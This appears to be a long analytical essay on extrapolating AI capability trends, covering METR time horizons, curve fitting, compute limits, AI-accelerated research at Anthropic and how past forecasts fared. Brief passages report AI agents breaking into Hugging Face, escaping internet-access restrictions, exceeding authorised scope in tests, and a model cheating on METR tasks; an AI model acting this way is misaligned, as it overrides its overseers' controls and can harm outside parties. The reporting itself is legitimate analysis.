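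June's result was nearly useless for this purpose. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its standard setup, and its three estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours. The lowest almost exactly matches the slowest projection, while the highest is more than nine times the fastest.

By November, METR had a suite with much longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues report a new doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which falls between the January fits that start in 2023 and 2024. At that rate, January's 320 minutes would grow to 54 hours in a year. Hours on the new suite may not be strictly comparable with hours on the old one, so comparing the rates is safer. By that measure, the fit to all the data since 2019 was much too slow, while the fit since 2023 was somewhat too slow and the fit since 2024 too fast by a similar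 margin. The test isn't fully independent, because the November trend is presumably still based partly on models in the January table.

In March 2026, METR also corrected the modelling behind January's figures, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, the three projections for November would fall to about 15, 30 and 74 hours, even with unchanged doubling times. The doubling times would also lengthen slightly. For example, a doubling time of 88.6 days would become about 92 days if the reduction grew steadily to 20% over two years.

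An error in the starting level shifts the projection by the same number of doublings, however far ahead it goes. Lowering the starting level by 20%, about a third of a doubling, delays any given milestone by 63 days on the slowest trend and 29 on the fastest. The uncertainty in the original estimate was larger. METR's upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate, a difference of 1.2 doublings, or between three and a half and eight months. METR hoped to narrow that gap by adding more long tasks. An error of that size matters to a safety team working to a date, but an error in the doubling time matters more in the long run, because its effect grows with every month of the projection.

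### How far back to look

The analyst has to choose whether the data should start in, say, 2019 or 2024, because the regression doesn't determine it. A long window averages out random variation between individual models, but it may mix periods in which progress ran at different speeds. A short window is more relevant to the present but much noisier. If new record-setting models arrive at a steady rate, halving the window halves both the number of points and the time they span, which raises the standard error of the slope by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

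According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis of the January release posted on the forum LessWrong, METR's original report suggested that growth in time horizons might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. The suggestion was speculative because it rested on only six data points, but it turned out to be right. Anyone who had sensibly waited for more data would have spent much of 2025 planning around a rate that was too slow.

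The growth rate in that analysis's title, ten times a year, is equivalent to a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same as METR's figure in November. The analysis also forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 because of how companies divide their compute. METR's November figure shows no sign of this slowdown, though the forecast period has another year left.

A forecaster who chooses the window after looking at the chart tends to start it where the points climb most steeply, and that fit will overstate the trend even if the underlying rate never changed. Forecasters can guard against this by choosing the window before seeing the latest results, or by reporting several windows, as METR did.

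The same choice affects claims that progress has sped up, because they compare one window with another. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a study in which METR used internal Anthropic data. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case the ratio exaggerates the change. The ratio also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had earlier published an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released.

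If the speed-up is real and continues, a single line fitted to both periods will project growth that is too slow. Whether it continues depends on its causes, which a regression on release dates can't identify.

### Why a plateau is hard to see coming

Exponential growth has to stop eventually, and many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens below a ceiling. The early part of a sigmoid is almost exactly exponential, so it is hard for forecasters to tell from early data whether AI is on one.

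Write the sigmoid as

*S*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed and *m* is the midpoint, the date at which the curve reaches half the ceiling. Well before the midpoint, *t* − *m* is a large negative number, so the exponential term in the denominator is far bigger than 1. Dropping the 1 leaves

*S*(*t*) ≈ *L* × e^(*k*(*t* − *m*))

which is an exponential with a doubling time of ln 2/*k*. Dividing the exact formula by this approximation gives 1 − *S*/*L*. In other words, the curve falls short of the exponential by the fraction of the ceiling it has already reached. At 3% of the ceiling, it is 3% below the exponential. One doubling time before the midpoint, it is 33% below, and at the midpoint itself it is 50% below. METR's upper bound for Opus 4.5 was more than double its central estimate, so even a technology halfway to its ceiling might look,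 to METR, like one that was still growing exponentially.

Early data cannot determine the height of the ceiling either. In the approximation, *L* and *m* appear only together, as *L* × e^(−*km*), so doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the early curve unchanged. Fitting a sigmoid to data from that stage will still produce a value for the ceiling, but that value will be largely determined by noise.

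A third possibility is that growth is faster than exponential, as the scenario *AI 2027* assumes in its forecast of time horizons. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before. If the first takes *d* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* less than the previous one, the doubling times add up to *d*/*r* months, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If *d* is 4 months and *r* is 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

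The table compares this curve with an ordinary exponential that doubles every four months and with a sigmoid whose ceiling is 50 times the present level. All three start at 1 and initially grow at about the same rate.

| Months from now | Sigmoid | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.4 |
| 24 | 28 | 64 | 415 |
| 36 | 46 | 512 | 3.8 million |

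After a year, the highest curve is only 1.5 times the lowest, well within the error of METR's measurements, so data from the year in which the decision has to be made will probably fit all three curves. After three years, one curve implies that the technology has nearly stopped improving, while another implies extraordinary capabilities.

An infinite time horizon is more plausible than it sounds. A person who can manage a two-month project can usually manage a four-month one, so later doublings may require fewer new skills than earlier ones. If AI ever matches people at work of any length, its horizon on this measure has no upper limit. Better models may also speed up the research that produces their successors. These are reasons to take the curve's shape seriously, but they don't establish a value for *r*, which almost entirely determines when the curve shoots upwards. With a shrinkage of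 5% instead of 10%, that happens after 80 months instead of 40.

The discussion under tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, shows how hard it is to test a faster-than-exponential curve. When METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes in August 2025, one commenter called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose curve predicted 4 hours by the end of that year. In November, Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes, about a ninth of the prediction. But a chart in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* shows Mythos Preview reaching 4 hours in early 2026, a few months late. This doesn't vindicate the curve, which climbs much further by the end of 2026, but anyone grading it should give the error in both hours and months.

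### A plateau that should already have arrived

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a plateau fits METR's data about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. Their curve has its midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared, whereas Kwa and colleagues had also considered a sigmoid but put its midpoint far in the future.

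Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizons themselves, whereas METR fitted its exponential to their logarithms. On the raw scale, a ten-minute error counts equally for a model with a horizon of seconds and one with a horizon of nearly three hours. The older models therefore have almost no influence, and the fit depends mainly on the models since late 2024, whose horizons had risen by roughly similar numbers of minutes. On a logarithmic scale, the same points look like steady proportional growth. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because each curve minimises a different kind of error.

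Their stated aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to publish a rigorous forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. Still, a sigmoid with a known midpoint has a ceiling, which later models can exceed. In June 2025, OpenAI's o3 held the record at 1 hour 32 minutes, according to figures that tdo collected. If that is about half the ceiling, the ceiling is a little over three hours. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5, released days after the last model in their data, was 4 hours 49 minutes, so the curve had failed before the paper came out. Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, and Mythos Preview, at 16, exceeded the ceiling by even more.

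Their second model treats capability as the product of two technologies, each with its own S-curve: the base language model and training in step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. In this model, base models passed their midpoint in November 2024 while reasoning took over as the source of growth, which made the two S-curves look like one exponential. The fitted midpoint for reasoning is 6 June 2026.

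If this hypothesis were right, growth should have slowed noticeably by the autumn of 2026, because one component would be well past its midpoint and the other just past it. But METR's November doubling time was 3.6 months, slightly shorter than the four months Newsroom America gives for the original plot. The version of the hypothesis with specific dates has now failed on both of them, though five months is a short test and the evidence comes from tasks that a computer can score.

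The undated version still holds, because a new technology can always start another sigmoid. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about the product of several equally spaced sigmoids. Their growth rates add up while all of them are in their early phase, and the total growth rate falls each time one passes its midpoint. Growth from a fixed set of technologies therefore gradually slows and then stops. For the trend to stay straight, new methods have to arrive about as fast as old ones run out, and for it to steepen, as METR's did after 2024, they have to arrive faster. Extrapolating the METR trend is thus partly a bet that researchers will keep finding such methods. Their success so far is decent evidence that they will do so over the next year, but weaker evidence for the next five.

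### How errors grow with distance

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), a study of how the costs of many technologies had fallen over time, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how much less reliable a five-year forecast is than a one-year forecast. They modelled the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift, which means it changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The effect of each shock is permanent, so a shock in one year shifts the whole future path.

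This differs from the regression used so far, which assumes that a model above the line is a temporary exception. In a random walk, the forecast starts from the latest value, because the process has no line to return to. If the forecaster estimates the drift from *n* past steps and projects τ steps ahead, the typical error is

σ × √(τ + τ²/*n*)

where σ is the typical size of one shock. The first term under the root comes from the shocks still to come. The second comes from having estimated the drift with limited data, and it grows with the square of the distance. At first the future shocks dominate. Once the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, the two terms are equal, and beyond that the error in the drift takes over.

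Suppose that AI horizons double every four months, a typical quarterly shock is half a doubling, and the forecaster has eight quarters of data. These inputs are invented but plausible. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within the ranges below.

| Distance | Central projection | Typical error in doublings | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 times | 1.2 | 3.4 to 19 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 2.0 | 16 to 256 times |
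| 3 years | 512 times | 2.7 | 77 to 3,400 times |

At four months per doubling, a difference of two doublings is only eight months, even though it makes the range of capability levels forecast for two years out look very wide. A safety team asking when models will reach a given level can therefore get a more usable answer from the same forecast than an investor asking what level they will reach on a given date.

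Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they repeatedly estimated the drift from a short run of past data and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicted, but they were larger than its simplest version allowed because years of faster and slower progress tended to cluster. After they corrected for this, the errors of very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution.

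That result gives some support to extrapolating trends in general, but it applies only partly to AI. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, which have natural units, and their selection left out technologies that had failed to improve. They could also calibrate their formula on decades of finished forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that AI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts for calibration, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction. Time horizons go back only to models from 2019, and METR has changed the test it uses to measure them. The formula is therefore best used to set a minimum width for the range of an AI forecast, and a forecaster who gives a narrower range needs a special reason for that confidence.

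The "Rosetta Stone" paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index shows how quickly uncertainty grows when even a well-measured trend is projected forward. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier had risen by 0.55 of their capability units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Using their formula for converting units into hours, this gives a doubling time of 4.1 months, with a range of 3.4 to 5.0. (They give about five months in the main text but calculate four in a footnote.) Extending the trend three years, to October 2028, they projected a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

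The projection's use of weeks is misleading. GPT-5 scored 2.65 units. Adding three years of growth at the lowest and highest rates gives 4.00 and 4.66 units, which the conversion formula turns into about 440 and 5,020 hours. These match the published 2.6 and 30 weeks only if a week has 168 hours. In 40-hour working weeks, the range is 11 to 125. The central rate gives 1,330 hours, which is about eight weeks of 168 hours or 33 working weeks, so the published figure of 17 weeks doesn't seem to follow from the same method.

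The interval also reflects only uncertainty in the slope, which alone makes its top 11.5 times its bottom. It leaves out both possible changes in the trend and error in the conversion to hours, which Ho and colleagues fitted to horizons of at most a few hours but apply here to hundreds or thousands. The researchers do warn that their forecast is naive and ignores whatever is driving the trend.

The projection has held up well so far where it can be checked. Epoch's published index uses a different scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and one of the paper's units is worth about 24 points. The projected growth on that scale is about 13 points a year, which would put the frontier at about 164 in September 2026, with a range of roughly 161 to 167. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's new model, which is within that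 range. However, this score tests only the first year of a three-year forecast, which is the easiest part to get right, and it doesn't test the claim about hours.

### Five thousand times more capable

People who repeat a projection often forget what it measures. METR's first paper projected that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take a person a month. Second Thoughts' May 2025 essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how readers took this as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. The essay argues that the study provided little evidence about such AI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The first point still holds, but the second depended on horizons doubling every seven months and has held up poorly.

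*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), which argues for moving AI development away from an economy built on growth, gives a strange reading of METR's 80% horizons. It fits a doubling time of about seven months and concludes that by 2030 AI will be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4" and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

The arithmetic is correct. A factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings, which at seven months each take just over seven years, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the spring of 2030. The problem is the word "capable", because the factor of 5,000 applies to the 80% time horizon. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and 200 times that is 83 hours. The projection is therefore that in 2030 a model will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person about two working weeks. A reader can use this striking claim to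 ask, for example, which two-week tasks a firm would hand over at that success rate.

Someone who can do a two-week job is clearly more capable than someone who can only do a one-minute job, but not "5,000 times more capable", because the number of minutes in a job doesn't measure the ability needed to do it. O'Neill and colleagues note that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, but even if it did, it would still be a trend in how long the tasks take, not in capability.

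The mistake gets worse as the trend gets faster. With a doubling time of four months, task length grows by a factor of more than 10,000 between GPT-5 and early 2030, instead of 200, and reaches about two working years at 80% success. One sensible reason to doubt that projection is that no one has built a test with tasks that long.

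## Checking what drives the trend

Time horizons double every few months because companies keep training models with more compute and better methods. The fitted line would project the same growth even if every chip factory closed tomorrow, so a forecaster has to check separately whether compute and methods will keep improving throughout the forecast period.

### The inputs and their limits

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Recent growth is less certain because leading developers now rarely publish the figures. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which tries to explain Claude Mythos Preview's sudden jump in capability, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models.

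Money and chips both limit this growth. Epoch AI researchers found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, which would multiply it by about 80 in five years. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If the computing power used in the largest training run grows fivefold each year, its share of that stock rises by about half annually. Starting from 2% today, the largest run would need the entire stock within ten years, and paying customers would be competing for the same chips long before then.

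Electricity may limit growth sooner. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected in 2025 that the largest training run of 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. In a 2024 study of these limits, Epoch AI concluded that training compute could probably keep growing at its recent pace until 2030, reaching about 10,000 times the amount used for GPT-4. It expected electricity and chip production to be the tightest constraints.

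Developers also need text to train on. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the public stock of human writing contained about 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Running out of text is less serious than it once seemed, because models can generate some of their own training data and reinforcement learning depends more on problems with checkable answers than on prose.

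Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this requirement had halved every eight months for language models, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. No one knows the limit of this source of progress. It may also depend on growth in compute, because some new methods only help in very large training runs, and researchers need compute to test any method.

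### Ord on the cost of running models

Reasoning models usually do better when they produce more text before answering, so the compute used to run a model has become a major source of better results. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the average length of reasoning models' answers to benchmark questions was growing about fivefold a year.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks progress will slow because much of the recent gain came from letting models reason for longer. A company pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over every user, but it pays for longer reasoning each time someone asks a question. Ord argues that further gains of this kind will therefore raise the cost of every task. He also reads OpenAI's published charts as showing that getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning instead takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. In a 2026 discussion on the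 Effective Altruism Forum, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, and that there is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales. Epoch's own price study had found that the cost of matching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task.

The reply is convincing for older capabilities but less so for the frontier, where each new level is expensive when it first appears. If a task costs $1,000 at first and the price falls tenfold a year, it costs $10 two years later. Ord's argument may therefore matter most for the delay between a demonstration and widespread use. An investor who needs millions of customers has to wait for the price to fall, but a well-funded attacker may not have to.

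### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

AI is now an input to its own development. If models help researchers build better models, the trend could steepen even without faster growth in chips or staff. The quantity to estimate is the AI-attributable acceleration, the part of a speed-up in AI progress that comes from using AI in AI research.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards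 Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the assessment at length, reports that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project shared this judgment, though they still disagreed among themselves. They based it partly on a 1.9-fold rise in the growth rate of Anthropic's benchmark index, and partly on other evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

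METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.18 times the old rate. But METR was substantially uncertain about the 80% figure, and thought other causes had played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

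The argument for the 80% rests partly on ruling out other explanations. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not, in METR's view, explain why it lasted. The timing also fits, since the line steepens at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. One researcher told METR that promising directions had emerged "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

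Employees' estimates of their own productivity are much weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months before. Even if they were right, the company would not move 12 times as fast. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 54% of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

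They may well be wrong. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about how much value AI added to their work, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overrate the help they get. Experiments would be better, but they are becoming harder to run. In February, METR called the data from its latest trial with software developers unreliable, partly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who refuse are probably the ones AI helps most, so their absence would make the measured benefit too small.

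Counts of output can rise faster than productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details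 were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That motive is reasonable, but outsiders must still rely on an expert opinion that they cannot test.

### Other explanations for the steeper line

Ord has a simpler explanation for the public chart. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and such runs tend to bring a one-off jump. Suppose an index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19. If a jump supplied 5 of those points, the underlying rate is 14, and progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4. Ord gets the same factor for Anthropic after allowing for Mythos. The difference matters to a forecaster because only the faster underlying rate carries on into next year.

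80,000 Hours calls this the strongest pushback it has seen. It cites a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says the test scores were never METR's main reason, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. This may be true, but readers would have to discount the weakness because of evidence they cannot see.

METR also got a ratio of 1.4, using a different method, when it included models from all developers. It offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so part of the rise was catch-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Naam prefers the first explanation. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This does not necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute, because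 a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

The objection that seems to me hardest to dismiss comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024.

It points out that the rate of improvement of OpenAI's models also roughly doubled in 2024, as the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate showed no such increase until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic may simply have done so later.

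Epoch AI's findings give this idea some support. It found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Anthropic's speed-up persisted, but that doesn't count against the idea, because OpenAI's also persisted at a time when coding agents were too weak to explain it.

If Anthropic has only adopted a better training method, its trend line should stay at the new slope. If AI is doing more of the research with each new model, the line should keep getting steeper. Another year of results should help distinguish these explanations, provided that Anthropic publishes scores for the models it does not release.

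### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI could double the pace of research once without accelerating it further. A paper led by the economist Tom Cunningham models another possibility, in which better AI speeds up research enough to produce still faster improvement, and the cycle continues without outside help. He and Parker Whitfill introduced it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for METR in July 2026.

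Each doubling of AI capability increases how much research gets done, but it also uses up the easier ideas, so the next doubling takes more work. A calculation much simpler than a full economic model shows that a modest difference in how much research effort grows with each doubling, which is unknown, decides whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and the work required doubles each time. If research effort grows by a factor of only 1.6, the next two doublings take 5 and 6.25 months, and the feedback fades. If it grows by a factor of 2.3, they take about 3.5 and 3 months, and progress accelerates as in the faster-than-exponential curve.

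Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into stages and applies METR's findings to each. Better models seem to have added much more research labour than he had expected. It is less clear whether that labour keeps producing progress without more compute for experiments. He thinks a twofold speed-up already rules out the most pessimistic claims about compute bottlenecks, but a bottleneck could still appear later. He moved strongly towards expecting AI research to be automated soon, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion in capability afterwards.

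METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this because its view had changed several times as more information came in. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a year. That forecast depends mostly on the acceleration compounding, and one measured doubling of the pace cannot establish that another will follow, especially when nobody agrees on what caused the first.

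### Investors pay for the trend they are forecasting

Companies raise much of the money for compute by pointing to the trend that compute has produced. METR published its assessment in the same month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes the offering as possibly the largest ever. Investors who bought shares because Anthropic was improving twice as fast would be helping to pay for further improvement.

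This feedback loop can also work in reverse. If investors lose confidence, perhaps after a fall in AI shares, capital becomes more expensive and companies order fewer chips. Data centres already under construction would still open, so models might keep improving at the old rate for a year or more. Progress would then slow, and the slowdown would seem to prove that the doubters had understood the technology better, even if their doubts had caused it.

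If investors pull back, how much progress slows depends on whether improving algorithms also requires compute. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms become three times more efficient each year, and time horizons double every four months. Suppose also that the rate at which horizons double is proportional to the sum of the logarithmic growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency. Investors then pull back, and compute takes two years to grow fivefold instead of one.

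| Case | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth continues | 4 months | 64 times | 20 months |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms unaffected | 5.7 months | 19 times | 28 months |
| Compute growth and algorithmic progress both halve | 8 months | 8 times | 40 months |

In the middle row, the combined growth rate falls from ln 5 + ln 3 = 2.71 to ½ ln 5 + ln 3 = 1.90, which is 70% of its former value, so the doubling time rises from 4 months to 4 / 0.70 = 5.7 months. The last row is more realistic if most algorithmic progress comes from experiments that need a growing supply of chips. A safety team would have 8 to 20 more months before a capability five doublings away arrives. At the end of the second year, the investors would get at least an eighth but less than a third of the capability they had projected, from companies that were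 already short of money.

An investor who treats disappointing sales and slower technical progress as independent risks will therefore underestimate the chance of both. Overconfident investors can also fund real progress, though this does not guarantee that anyone will profit from it.

### When developers choose to slow down

Companies can also slow the trend deliberately. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and, as it explained in *Path to Astra*, delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September, an agent in another training run got round restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A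 few days later, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

With a four-month doubling time, stopping all progress for two weeks would leave the horizon about 8% lower than it would otherwise have been, a difference too small to show up in METR's measurements. Stopping for six months would leave it 65% lower, but even a pause that long would affect the frontier only if rivals also stopped or were too far behind to take the lead.

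Shelving a release has a different effect because the model still exists. Anyone who follows public models sees progress slow, while the developer may continue to use the better model in its own research. The public trend is the relevant one for a customer, but it can badly mislead a government that wants to know what the leading companies have built.

A longer halt would probably require an agreement. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, since a halt by one company would just change who leads. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace of improvement. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed.

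Regression can't estimate the chance that such an agreement succeeds. That chance also depends on the trend, since companies paused in 2026 after their models did something alarming, and more capable models can do more alarming things. A forecaster can estimate the trend without a halt and then add a halt as a separate case. If a capability is due in 20 months and there is a 20% chance of a six-month halt before then, the average forecast moves later by only about five weeks. A safety team should still plan for month 20, because there is an 80% chance that the halt doesn't happen.

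## Checking how past forecasts turned out

The target dates of many AI predictions have now passed. Forecasters mostly underestimated test scores, at least until 2025, but mostly overestimated how much AI would do on the roads and in offices, and how soon.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can only be scored if it could turn out wrong by a stated date. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 without defining the term precisely enough to test the prediction. Redwood Research, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, proposed a testable definition and put the chance of meeting it by then at about 6%. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews eight predictions from a 2024 essay that expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most paid work as well as people, by 2027. Three are on track, one is clearly wrong, and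 four are open or too early to grade. The scorecard also states what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to shift the standard later.

A hit rate is hard to interpret without the probabilities assigned to the forecasts. The State of AI Report, an annual review, publicly grades its own predictions, which few commentators do. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so 48% were fully right. A forecaster can reach 95% by predicting only near-certainties, which tells readers nothing useful, so 48% would be superb if the predictions were all long shots.

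The usual measure for probability forecasts on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Redwood's 6% forecast will score 0.004 if powerful AI doesn't arrive by the forecast's deadline and 0.88 if it does.

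Forecasts of a quantity need to be compared with a simple trend line, because a forecaster who can't beat it has added nothing. Suppose a forecaster predicts five benchmark scores a year ahead and gives an 80% interval for each. The trend line adds each benchmark's gain from the previous year to its latest score. The figures are invented.

| Benchmark | 80% interval | Forecaster's median | Trend line | Outcome |
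|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50–70 | 60 | 66 | 72 |
| B | 30–50 | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| C | 65–85 | 75 | 78 | 74 |
| D | 20–40 | 28 | 38 | 47 |
| E | 55–75 | 65 | 70 | 76 |

Her medians miss by 10.4 points on average and the trend line by 5.8, so her judgment made the forecasts worse. Only two of her five intervals contain the outcome, when about four should. If her intervals were sound and the questions independent, two or fewer would contain it about 6% of the time, so the result is suspicious but not conclusive. The direction of the errors is more useful. Four of her medians were too low and one was slightly too high, and on average they were 10 points too low. She should raise her forecasts as well as widen her intervals.

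Benchmark C has to stay in the record even though it contradicts the claim that AI always beats expectations. The five questions may not be independent. If one new training method raised four of the scores, the forecaster's four errors are closer to one mistake than four.

### Test scores that rose faster than expected

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned from professional forecasters on four AI benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%.

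Two of the four outcomes fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Well-calibrated intervals would miss at least two of four outcomes only about one time in twenty. The forecasters erred in the other direction on image recognition under deliberate interference, where progress was slower than they expected. Steinhardt acknowledged that his own predictions were worse than theirs.

The forecasters had expected MATH scores of around 50% in 2025, but models reached that score three years early, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% in 2024. A trend line would hardly have helped, because the benchmark was only months old when the forecasters saw it. On MMLU, Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and that many later models scored in the high 80s, too close together to rank.

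The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) made predictions and tried to persuade each other. In 2025, FRI reviewed the near-term questions, four of which concerned AI test results. On those four, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts had given them 24.6%.

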